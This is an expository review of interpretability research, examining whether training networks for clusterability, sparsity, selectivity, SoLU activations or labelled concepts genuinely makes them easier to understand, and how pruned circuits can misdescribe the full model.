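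Finding a subnetwork that recognizes ships wouldn't prove that the complete network recognizes them the same way. Training a mask is a search for a subnetwork that works, and such searches can succeed even in networks with random weights. Béna and Goodman therefore checked that their masks performed substantially better in trained networks than in random ones.

Probes have the same weakness. In the 2021 experiment, retraining a full output layer gave excellent accuracy even when the recurrent weights were random, because the activations still contained most of the image. Béna and Goodman had to add a bottleneck of five neurons before the probe could show what the module had computed. A successful probe shows that information is present in a cluster, but not that the cluster extracted it or that the network uses it.

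### Similar inputs or similar effects

Even with reliable tests, "doing the same job" can mean either responding to the same inputs or having the same effect on the outputs. This distinction explains the mismatch Lange and colleagues found between upstream and downstream clusters. Different upstream measures usually produced similar clusters, as did different downstream measures.

A network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs illustrates how the mismatch can arise:

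| Hidden neuron | Receives | Feeds |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 | y1 |
| h2 | x1 | y2 |
| h3 | x2 | y1 |
| h4 | x2 | y2 |

Grouping the neurons by input puts h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, while grouping them by effect puts h1 with h3 and h2 with h4. Both groupings describe the network correctly.

This may explain why the two tests by Rossigneux and Haroun disagree about clusters trained on C. One test measures which cluster responds most strongly to a class, and the other measures the effect of removing a cluster. The clusters could respond to much the same images and still contribute to different answers.

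Training on C can also make the two groupings match. If the score covers only one of the two weight matrices in this example, it can be perfect without any change to the network. If it covers both, with x1 and y1 in one cluster and x2 and y2 in the other, h2 and h3 each have a connection that crosses between clusters, whichever cluster they belong to. A perfect score then requires cutting both paths, which stops y1 from depending on x2 and y2 from depending on x1. Each cluster now has its own input and output, but the network no longer computes the original function.

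## Whether high-scoring networks are easier to read

A cluster that has its own job helps an analyst only if someone can work out how it does that job. Nobody who trained a network on C appears to have tested this by asking people or automated tools to explain its clusters. Golechha and colleagues instead counted the weights a network needs to recognize one label, and treat a lower count as a proxy for greater interpretability.

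### Effective circuit size

The count comes from pruning:

1. Pick a trained network and a label, such as "ship".
2. Remove a connection and check the loss and accuracy. If they hardly change, leave the connection out. Otherwise, put it back.
3. Repeat until every remaining connection matters.
4. Divide the number of remaining weights by the number in the whole network.

The result is the effective circuit size for that label. In the running example with all eight weights at 1, y1 depends on six of them, so its size is 6/8, or 0.75. With only the straight connections, it is 2/8, or 0.25. The size also depends on how strictly the pruning must preserve the output. If it only has to preserve whether y1 is positive, one hidden neuron is enough, because h1 and h2 are copies of each other. That leaves three of the eight weights, a size of 0.375.

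The table shows the results for the two image classifiers. The totals are calculated from the layer sizes that Golechha and colleagues list, and the upper limits are taken from the scales of their charts.

| Network | Weights in total | Weights in an unclustered circuit | Extra weights in unclustered circuits, average | Range over ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267,312 | at most about 2,700 | 61% | 33% to 90% |
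| MNIST | 54,912 | at most about 1,900 | 38% | 8% to 68% |

Equivalently, the clustered networks' circuits were on average 37% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 26% smaller on MNIST. These figures are rough. All ten CIFAR-10 percentages correspond to simple ratios such as 13/7 and 19/10, which suggests that Golechha and colleagues rounded the circuit sizes before comparing them, probably to the nearest 0.05% of the network, or about 130 weights. They also don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

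In 2024, Golechha and colleagues concluded directly from the smaller circuits that the clustered model was easier to interpret. But a clustered circuit may still contain more than a thousand weights, which is too many to read one by one.

### Fewer weights by construction

Training on C pushes the weights between clusters towards zero, and pruning usually removes such weights because they rarely matter. Effective circuit size counts the weights that survive pruning, so it could fall because of the training target even if the remaining computation is no simpler.

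In the third version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues try to rule this out. They count 1,024 connections between clusters among the CIFAR-10 network's 271,424 parameters. They argue that setting all these connections to zero would remove only 0.37% of the parameters, so the smaller circuits probably reflect a deeper restructuring.

The count of 1,024 is wrong, because that is the number of weights inside the clusters (four blocks of 16 × 16). The other 3,072 of the matrix's 4,096 weights run between clusters. The larger problem is that the argument compares the weights between clusters with the whole network, when a circuit contains at most about 1% of the network. Given the reported percentages, no clustered circuit can be more than about 1,270 weights smaller than its unclustered counterpart. That is less than half of the 3,072 weights that the regularizer pushed towards zero, so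 there are enough such weights to account for the entire difference in size.

Whether losing weights from the clustered matrix explains the result depends on how the circuits' weights are spread across layers. If pruning kept the same share of every layer, only about 40 of an unclustered circuit's 2,700 weights would be in the clustered matrix, too few for their loss to explain the result. But pruning often removes a larger share of a big layer than of a small one, and the first hidden layer has 262,144 incoming weights, so the clustered matrix could hold more than 40 of the circuit's weights. Counting the surviving weights in each layer would show how much of the reduction came from the clustered matrix.

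The missing connections could also lead to savings in other layers. Each neuron in the first hidden layer receives 4,096 weights. If it feeds 16 neurons in the next layer instead of 64, it is more likely to be irrelevant to a given label, in which case pruning can remove all its incoming weights too.

The MNIST results are some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that circuits shrink in proportion to the share of weights removed. Weights between clusters make up 5.6% of the MNIST network's total, compared with 1.1% on CIFAR-10, because a matrix of the same size is a much larger share of the MNIST network. But the circuits shrank less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

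A direct control would compare two networks that have the same number of connections in the middle matrix:

- In one, the 1,024 connections form four blocks.
- In the other, each neuron in the second hidden layer receives input from 16 neurons chosen at random from the whole first hidden layer.

None of the three versions of the work compares the network with blocks to an equally sparse network without them. To make that comparison, a researcher would train both networks and then prune them to the same accuracy for each label. If their circuits were equally small, sparsity would explain the reduction in circuit size. If the network with blocks had smaller circuits, the arrangement into blocks would matter. Choosing different neurons for each block would not be a useful control, because any choice of blocks is equivalent before training.

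### A comparison with ordinary sparsity

The closest existing control concerns brain-inspired modular training, which penalizes long connections and swaps neurons to shorten them. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) trained MLPs on MNIST with the full method, parts of it, and none of it.

Nainani then used activation patching to look for circuits that detect circles and straight lines. For circles, the network first processes an 8 and then a 3, which looks similar but has no closed loops. A program copies one neuron's activation from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3 and measures how far the resulting output is from the output for the 8. The circuit consists of the neurons in each layer that bring the output closest to the output for the 8.

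The table shows the percentage of connections left in each circuit and the remaining difference in output, where lower is better.

| Training | Connections left, circles | Connections left, lines | Output difference, circles | Output difference, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 13.7% | 13.7% | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| L1 penalty only | 4.5% | 4.4% | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| L1 and swaps | 3.7% | 4.2% | 1.95 | 1.69 |
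| L1 weighted by distance | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| Full method | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.27 | 1.33 |

An L1 penalty, which does not measure clustering, shrinks the circuits to about a third of their size. Adding a distance penalty and neuron swapping shrinks them to about a third of that. The L1 penalty alone accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction in connections.

The second reduction may not come from modularity either. The full method produces a sparser network overall, and Nainani notes that networks that are already sparse yield sparser circuits. In a sparse network, the same number of selected neurons has fewer connections. In the dense network, the circuits for both tasks have exactly the same sparsity, as one would expect if the number of neurons selected per layer determines the number of connections. A fair test of modularity would strengthen the L1 penalty until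 both networks had the same number of connections.

For circles, the circuits found with the full method also reproduce the original output more closely than those found with L1 alone, but for straight lines the difference is well within the margin of error. Part of the large gap from the dense network could be due to scale, since a regularized network may have smaller outputs. On images of 3s and 8s, the circle circuit was 97.0% accurate with the full method and 96.1% with L1 alone.

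### A smaller search space

Golechha and colleagues argue that separate clusters are useful even before anyone understands them, because they reduce the computation that interpretability methods need. Pruning and patching, for example, have fewer connections to test. The argument has some merit, because these methods are computationally demanding. Golechha and colleagues measured effective circuit size only on simple models, since removing edges one at a time took too much computation on larger ones.

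For a matrix with n completely separate clusters of equal size, the number of connections to test falls by a factor of n. But in the CIFAR-10 network only one small matrix is clustered, so a method that tests every connection would do about 1% less work. The reduction would be substantial only if the large matrices also split into clusters and the weights between clusters were exactly zero, because an analyst would have to test any nonzero weights between them too.

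In Nainani's experiment, the circuits for circles had about a tenth as many connections with the full method as in the dense network, but finding them took less than 2% less time (93.8 seconds instead of 95.4). Activation patching tests neurons one at a time, so it takes about as long in a sparse network with the same number of neurons. A method that tests connections might save much more time.

Reducing the compute needed to find circuits also doesn't make them easier to understand. Nainani warns that training for modularity could make a network so sparse that its neurons all become polysemantic, meaning that each responds to a mixture of unrelated inputs. For example, a neuron in a small "ship" circuit might respond to both water and cats' ears. The circuit would contain few weights, but an analyst would still have to work out what each neuron contributes on a particular image.

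In the third version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues still count smaller circuits and a smaller search space as improvements, but they conclude that their modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They suggest this may be because the score works at the wrong level of granularity.

### A known algorithm in a clustered network

Golechha and colleagues came closest to reading a clustered network when they studied the transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. They compared it with an algorithm that Neel Nanda and colleagues found in an ordinary transformer in 2023.

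The algorithm treats numbers as angles on a circle. For several frequencies k, the network represents the input a as cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), and does the same for b. Multiplying and adding these values produces the waves for a + b, because

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B,

and a similar identity holds for the sine. The network then gives every possible answer c the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over its frequencies.

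Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, which is 7 for 100 + 20. With k = 1 alone, 7 scores 1 and 8 scores 0.998. Adding k = 40 widens the gap, because 8 scores −0.61 on that wave. The totals are then 2 for 7 and 0.39 for 8.

Golechha and colleagues looked for this algorithm in the clustered model's embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a list of 128 values. They split the embedding into waves and found a pattern very similar to the ordinary model's. From this they infer that both models use the same algorithm.

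The evidence supports only part of that inference. The embedding shows how the network represents its inputs, but not whether the later layers combine the waves correctly. The analysis also treats the embedding as a whole, so it works just as well without clusters, and it confirmed an answer researchers already knew how to look for.

Golechha and colleagues nevertheless write that the clustered model is "much easier" to interpret. They cite a smaller search space in the attention matrices and a simpler representation space in the MLP. The second reason relies on the same kind of counting as their argument about linear regions. They don't describe anyone interpreting the two models and comparing the effort. If both models really use the same algorithm, an analyst has to understand that algorithm in either case.

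A better test would be whether each cluster handles its own frequencies. If silencing one block of the MLP removed only the wave with k = 40, an analyst could describe that block in a sentence and study it alone. If every block contributed to every wave, the clusters would not correspond to the algorithm's parts and might make the algorithm harder to read.

### Asking people and machines to explain the clusters

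Liu and colleagues propose testing readability more directly, by checking whether people can see the modules "with the naked eye". But they judged this by inspecting their own networks, and they already knew the formulas the networks had learned.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) went further in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* by testing their descriptions of clusters. They used a similar penalty on networks trained by trial and error to move an agent through small grid worlds. An algorithm found the clusters, and they matched each one to movement along one axis. To test a match, they set all the weights in the cluster to −50 and ran the agent for 10,000 episodes. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. In a less regularized network, disabling one cluster reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling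 the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

These descriptions are short, and the interventions could have contradicted them. However, the clusters include the output neurons for particular moves, and large negative weights into the "up" and "down" outputs will tend to suppress those moves whatever the rest of the cluster computes. The result is therefore better evidence of which outputs belong to a cluster than of how the cluster selects a move.

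At the penalty strength where clusters first appeared, the agents' average returns fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in two environments and by 0.8% in the third. The networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty, so sparsity may again account for much of the gain in readability.

The most useful finding came from a network that plays Pong. Its few remaining connections showed that it relied heavily on the opponent's position, which made it vulnerable to opponents that moved differently. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the network with little loss in performance. But this network had only one cluster, so the benefit came from sparsity. Other researchers had also already reported the same flaw. Soligo and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

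*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) used human evaluators to compare a network that has modules built into its architecture with MAC, a model that also works step by step but has no separate modules. The modular network answers questions about pictures of simple objects by choosing among modules such as "find" and "compare". Evaluators saw which words and image regions each model attended to. They rated the clarity of the steps from 1 to 4 and, in a separate task, predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

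| Model | Clarity | Correct predictions by evaluators | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, trained on expert sequences of modules | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modular, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

Both modular models looked much clearer than MAC, but evaluators could not predict the mistakes of the clearest-looking model reliably better than chance. A possible explanation in the paper is that this model learned to display the expected sequence without solving the problem that way. Evaluators predicted the other modular model's mistakes best, though its lead over MAC is within the margin of error. The margins imply only about 200 predictions per model. If clusterability training produces tidy diagrams, people's ratings of their clarity could be similarly misleading.

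Two recent papers describe automated tests that researchers could adapt. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies clusters of features found by a crosscoder, a tool related to sparse autoencoders. The language model GPT-4o reads descriptions of some features in a cluster, then tries to pick which of five other descriptions belongs to a feature from the same cluster, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. This tests whether a cluster has a common theme, but not whether that theme predicts what the cluster does on new inputs.

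*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) comes closer to such a prediction. It studies mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks called experts. An automated system describes each expert, and the researchers check whether the router favours that expert more on prompts designed for it than on prompts designed for other experts. Clusters trained on C have no router, so a similar test would have to measure their activations or the effect of silencing them.

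As of October 2026, no published study appears to have scored human or automated explanations of clusters in a network trained on C or the n-cut. An experiment could compare the block and scattered networks from the proposed control with an ordinary dense network. In each network, a language model would describe equal-sized groups of neurons based on the images that activate them most, then use its descriptions to predict how the groups respond to new images.

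## Other interpretability scores used as training targets

Researchers have also trained networks or searched for circuits using other properties that they associate with interpretability. In each case below, someone then checked the result with a different measure. None of these properties concerns clusters, so the results apply to clusterability only by analogy.

### Pushing class selectivity up and down

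Many explanations of image classifiers point to neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such neurons. For each channel of a convolutional network, they calculated a selectivity index,

SI = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest),

where μmax is the channel's average activation for its favourite class and μrest is its average for the other classes. The index is 0 if the channel responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They then subtracted α times the network's average index from the loss. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

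The main network was ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on small photographs from Tiny ImageNet. Without the regularizer, the average index was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. A channel with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the others. With α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was statistically the same as without the regularizer. Accuracy dropped below that level only when the index fell below about 0.10.

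By contrast, rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α, and with α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. Two other networks, trained on CIFAR-10, also lost accuracy when the regularizer rewarded selectivity. Penalizing selectivity reduced their accuracy only slightly. One of them, ResNet20, lost about two percentage points when its selectivity index fell to a twentieth of the ordinary value.

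Earlier researchers had compared selectivity with accuracy across networks, or removed selective neurons from trained ones. A correlation between selectivity and accuracy could come from something that affects both. Removing a neuron shows how a network performs without a part it learned to rely on, and a redundant neuron can mask the effect of the removal. The regularizer avoids both problems by changing how selective the network becomes during training, while keeping the architecture and data the same.

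Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity as well as rewarding it, which provides a control. With the reward alone, the drop in accuracy might have come from adding any strong term to the loss. But a penalty of the same strength raised accuracy in ResNet18, so the direction of the change matters. The regularizer may also change other properties of the network, so the design doesn't completely isolate selectivity.

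A network could also satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels, much as rotating a linear layer hides its separate computations from the n-cut. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. Stronger penalties also lowered this maximum, so the regularizer reduced selectivity overall. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so some of the selectivity there may have just moved into combinations of channels.

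These experiments show what the networks need to classify images, but not whether people find selective networks easier to understand, because nobody tried to explain the networks. A neuron can also be a good unit for tracing circuits without responding to only one class. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers describe its computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do.

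### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the architecture instead of the loss. They wanted to reduce the number of polysemantic neurons in language models, so they replaced the usual activation function with SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax gives each neuron in a layer a share between 0 and 1, with most of the total going to the neurons with the largest inputs. For a layer of four neurons, SoLU leaves the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (2, 2, 0, 0). Because a feature spread over two neurons loses about half its strength, training favors giving each feature its own neuron.

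Elhage and colleagues tested whether the neurons became easier to understand. For each of five model sizes, they drew 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. Raters didn't know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 passages of text that strongly activated it and had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

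In models with 1 to 40 layers, raters found a rule for about 60% of the SoLU neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, they found one for 42% and 33%, a difference of five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

SoLU alone made the models perform only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the standard deviation. But LayerNorm also undoes some of the pressure to represent each feature with a single neuron. It turns both (4, 4, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1), so a feature spread over two neurons regains the strength it lost to SoLU.

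Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models were using this route to keep features that don't line up with neurons. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, examples unrelated to these words were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples were which. The recovery in performance is also circumstantial evidence, because it came when the network could spread features across neurons again.

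The ratings would have missed such features, because raters saw only strong activations, measured before LayerNorm. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues write that they have become more pessimistic about the rating method. A neuron's strongest activations may share one theme while its weaker ones have several, and Elhage and colleagues found that the strong activations are a less reliable guide to the weaker ones when researchers optimize for clean strong activations. In later work, they examined examples across the full range of activations.

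Although the ratings were never part of the loss, the architecture encouraged clean, strong activations, and this alone made the ratings a poorer guide to the rest of the neuron's behaviour.

### Transformers with few weights

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have received closer scrutiny. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually keeps fewer weights, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. It also limits activations so that about one in four is non-zero.

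Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and built 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, a program learns which nodes to keep. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The program freezes each deleted node at its average activation and minimizes a combination of the task loss and the circuit's size. The target loss is 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

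The interpretability score is the number of connections in the resulting circuit. At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with similar overall performance. The training target accounts for some of this reduction, as it does with effective circuit size.

Drori (2026) avoided this problem in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* by counting nodes. On two of three language tasks, sparse models still had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

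Gao and colleagues also recognized that size is only a proxy, so they chose three circuits that looked simple and read them by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the second to predict the closing mark.

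Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If this explanation is right, a longer list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model makes this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than circuit size, because the explanation predicted errors on inputs that the pruning program hadn't used.

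The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think the sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori found several cases where a small circuit didn't work the way the complete model does. In one, the pruning program searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit it found was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she". Learning the nonsense rule wouldn't have helped the model predict text, so the program must have produced the behaviour largely by choosing which nodes to delete.

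Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should refer to the first person. The pruning prompts always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could get them right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works on sentences with two men or two women. The complete model was right on about 81% of these, so it must usually have followed the first rule. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct word a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences.

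Pruning also changed what individual nodes did. One node distinguished questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the original, so an analyst who studied only the pruned circuit would have wrongly concluded that the original model had a question detector.

These results don't directly refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their average values. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have had about 100 nodes even for predicting pronouns. Drori attributes the failures to the pruning program and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. But the choice of zeros shows how easily a researcher seeking small circuits with low task loss can adopt a misleading method.

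The pruning program can also use LayerNorm as a shortcut. If a circuit contributes only weakly to the right answer, deleting other nodes can shrink the total signal, and LayerNorm then amplifies what is left. Drori tried to prevent this by using the LayerNorm scaling factors from the complete model. This made the circuits much larger, but they generalized better in only one of the two models tested.

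*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) applies a similar correction to a vision transformer and is more relevant to clusterability. Pruning made the transformer's weights more modular, but it didn't shrink the circuits for recognizing individual classes. When circuits had to reproduce their models equally well, the share of nodes they contained was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger in four pruned models than in the dense model. The result depends partly on how the test replaces deleted nodes. When it used activations from other images instead of averages, one model with 90% of its weights removed showed no clear difference from the dense model. These networks weren't trained on a modularity score, but the results show that weights can become more modular without the computation becoming simpler.

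Other tests are more favourable to sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, including some from a model by Gao and colleagues. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights are interpretable, far more than in dense models. This evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on finding small circuits.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures circuits of 20 neurons on 16 prompts. On 14 of them, the circuit alone gave the expected word at least 95% of the probability that the full model did. Removing the circuit cut the probability to a median of 12% of its original value. For some prompts, much of the probability remained, which suggests that other neurons could do the same job. Each circuit comes from a single prompt, so these figures can't rule out the failure that Drori found, where a circuit fits the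 original examples but follows the wrong rule elsewhere.

### Keeping one metric out of training

The company Guide Labs built several interpretability measures into the training of a language model and deliberately left one out. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Before it predicts a word, a module splits its internal state into three parts:

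- known concepts, from a library of more than 33,000 labelled topics
- unknown concepts, which the model forms without labels
- a remainder that neither covers.

The score for each possible word is the sum of contributions from these parts. Madsen and colleagues track four metrics, and used smaller models to predict their values for Steerling-8B:

| Metric | What it measures | Does training target it? | Predicted | Measured |
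|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Errors in detecting labelled concepts | Yes | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Linear overlap between known and unknown concepts | Yes | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of the word scores that comes from known or unknown concepts | Yes, through a loss that shrinks the remainder | 0.915 | 0.876 |
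| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | Whether the words a concept promotes fit its label, from 1 to 5 | No | 3.870 | 3.770 |

Good values on the trained metrics are hard to interpret on their own. Suppose the known concepts contribute 1 to a word's score, the unknown concepts 8 and the remainder 1. Concept contribution is then 0.9, although the known concepts account for only a tenth of the total. The independence loss has the same weakness as the n-cut, because rescaling can lower it. Making the unknown part ten times smaller divides the loss by 100. Another term in the training loss counteracts this by requiring the unknown part to match whatever the known concepts leave over.

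To score known concept alignment, a language model rates how well the words that a concept promotes most strongly fit the concept's label and description. The training loss doesn't include this comparison. Training only teaches the model being evaluated to detect concepts in passages and to predict text. If the words still fit the label, the concept has probably acquired the meaning its designers intended. The ratings improved with more training computation in both types of model that Madsen and colleagues tested. They depended mainly on the amount of training text, while the concept and independence losses depended mainly on model size.

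This is useful evidence that training on the other metrics didn't make them meaningless, but it comes from the model's developers and relies on an automated judge. The judge is given only the words that a concept promotes most, so, like the SoLU raters, it can miss other information the concept carries. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. If its top words were all about sports, it would still get a high rating. The results show improvement with scale but not an advantage over ordinary training, because an ordinary model has no labelled concepts to rate.

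Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module changes the exponents relating performance to computation, which means the performance gap changes as models grow, though they describe the gap as a small, fixed offset. In their fits, the loss fell faster with the module than without it. They attribute this to the smallest models, where the concept library takes up most of the parameters and makes performance look unusually poor.

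### Designing interpretability in or keeping the score as a diagnostic

The trained property survived best in the weight-sparse transformers, because a weight of exactly zero carries no signal that a later layer could amplify. Counting nonzero weights therefore measures the network's actual connections, and both the errors on long lists and the tests of single weights suggest that having fewer connections makes the network easier to understand. Measures based on only part of the network were less reliable. SoLU made strong activations cleaner, but other features probably survived in weak ones, and pruning for small circuits sometimes produced behaviour that the complete model didn't have. The selectivity index tracked selectivity, but increasing it damaged the networks.

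Madsen and colleagues make the broadest argument for designing models to be interpretable. Ordinary training optimizes only for prediction, so it does not push a network to develop the structure that analysts later look for. Sparse autoencoders, for example, find different features when trained from different random starting points. If a model has to calculate its predictions from labelled concepts, those concepts are at least part of the computation. Elhage and colleagues add that two networks can perform equally well even when one is much easier to read, so some gains in readability may reduce performance only slightly.

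One argument for keeping scores as diagnostics is that a good score is better evidence when training didn't reward it, as with indirect pressures towards modularity. Researchers can also apply diagnostics to the models people actually use, whereas studying a specially trained model mainly helps explain that model. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need for special training a downside that he accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. Results from Arora and colleagues suggest that researchers can trace sparse circuits in ordinary language models without special training.

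Gao and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside a dense one and learning maps between their activations. They changed a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then carried the change over to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on predicting a colon after a line of code, showed a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

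Training on one measure and holding back another is a less demanding compromise, but the second measure has to be able to give a low score when the first is misleadingly high. A second rating of strong activations would have missed the same features the SoLU raters missed. Drori's sentences with two men or two women were a useful test because the pruning program had never used them. Researchers also have to avoid using the held-back measure to choose between designs, because that would make it a target too.
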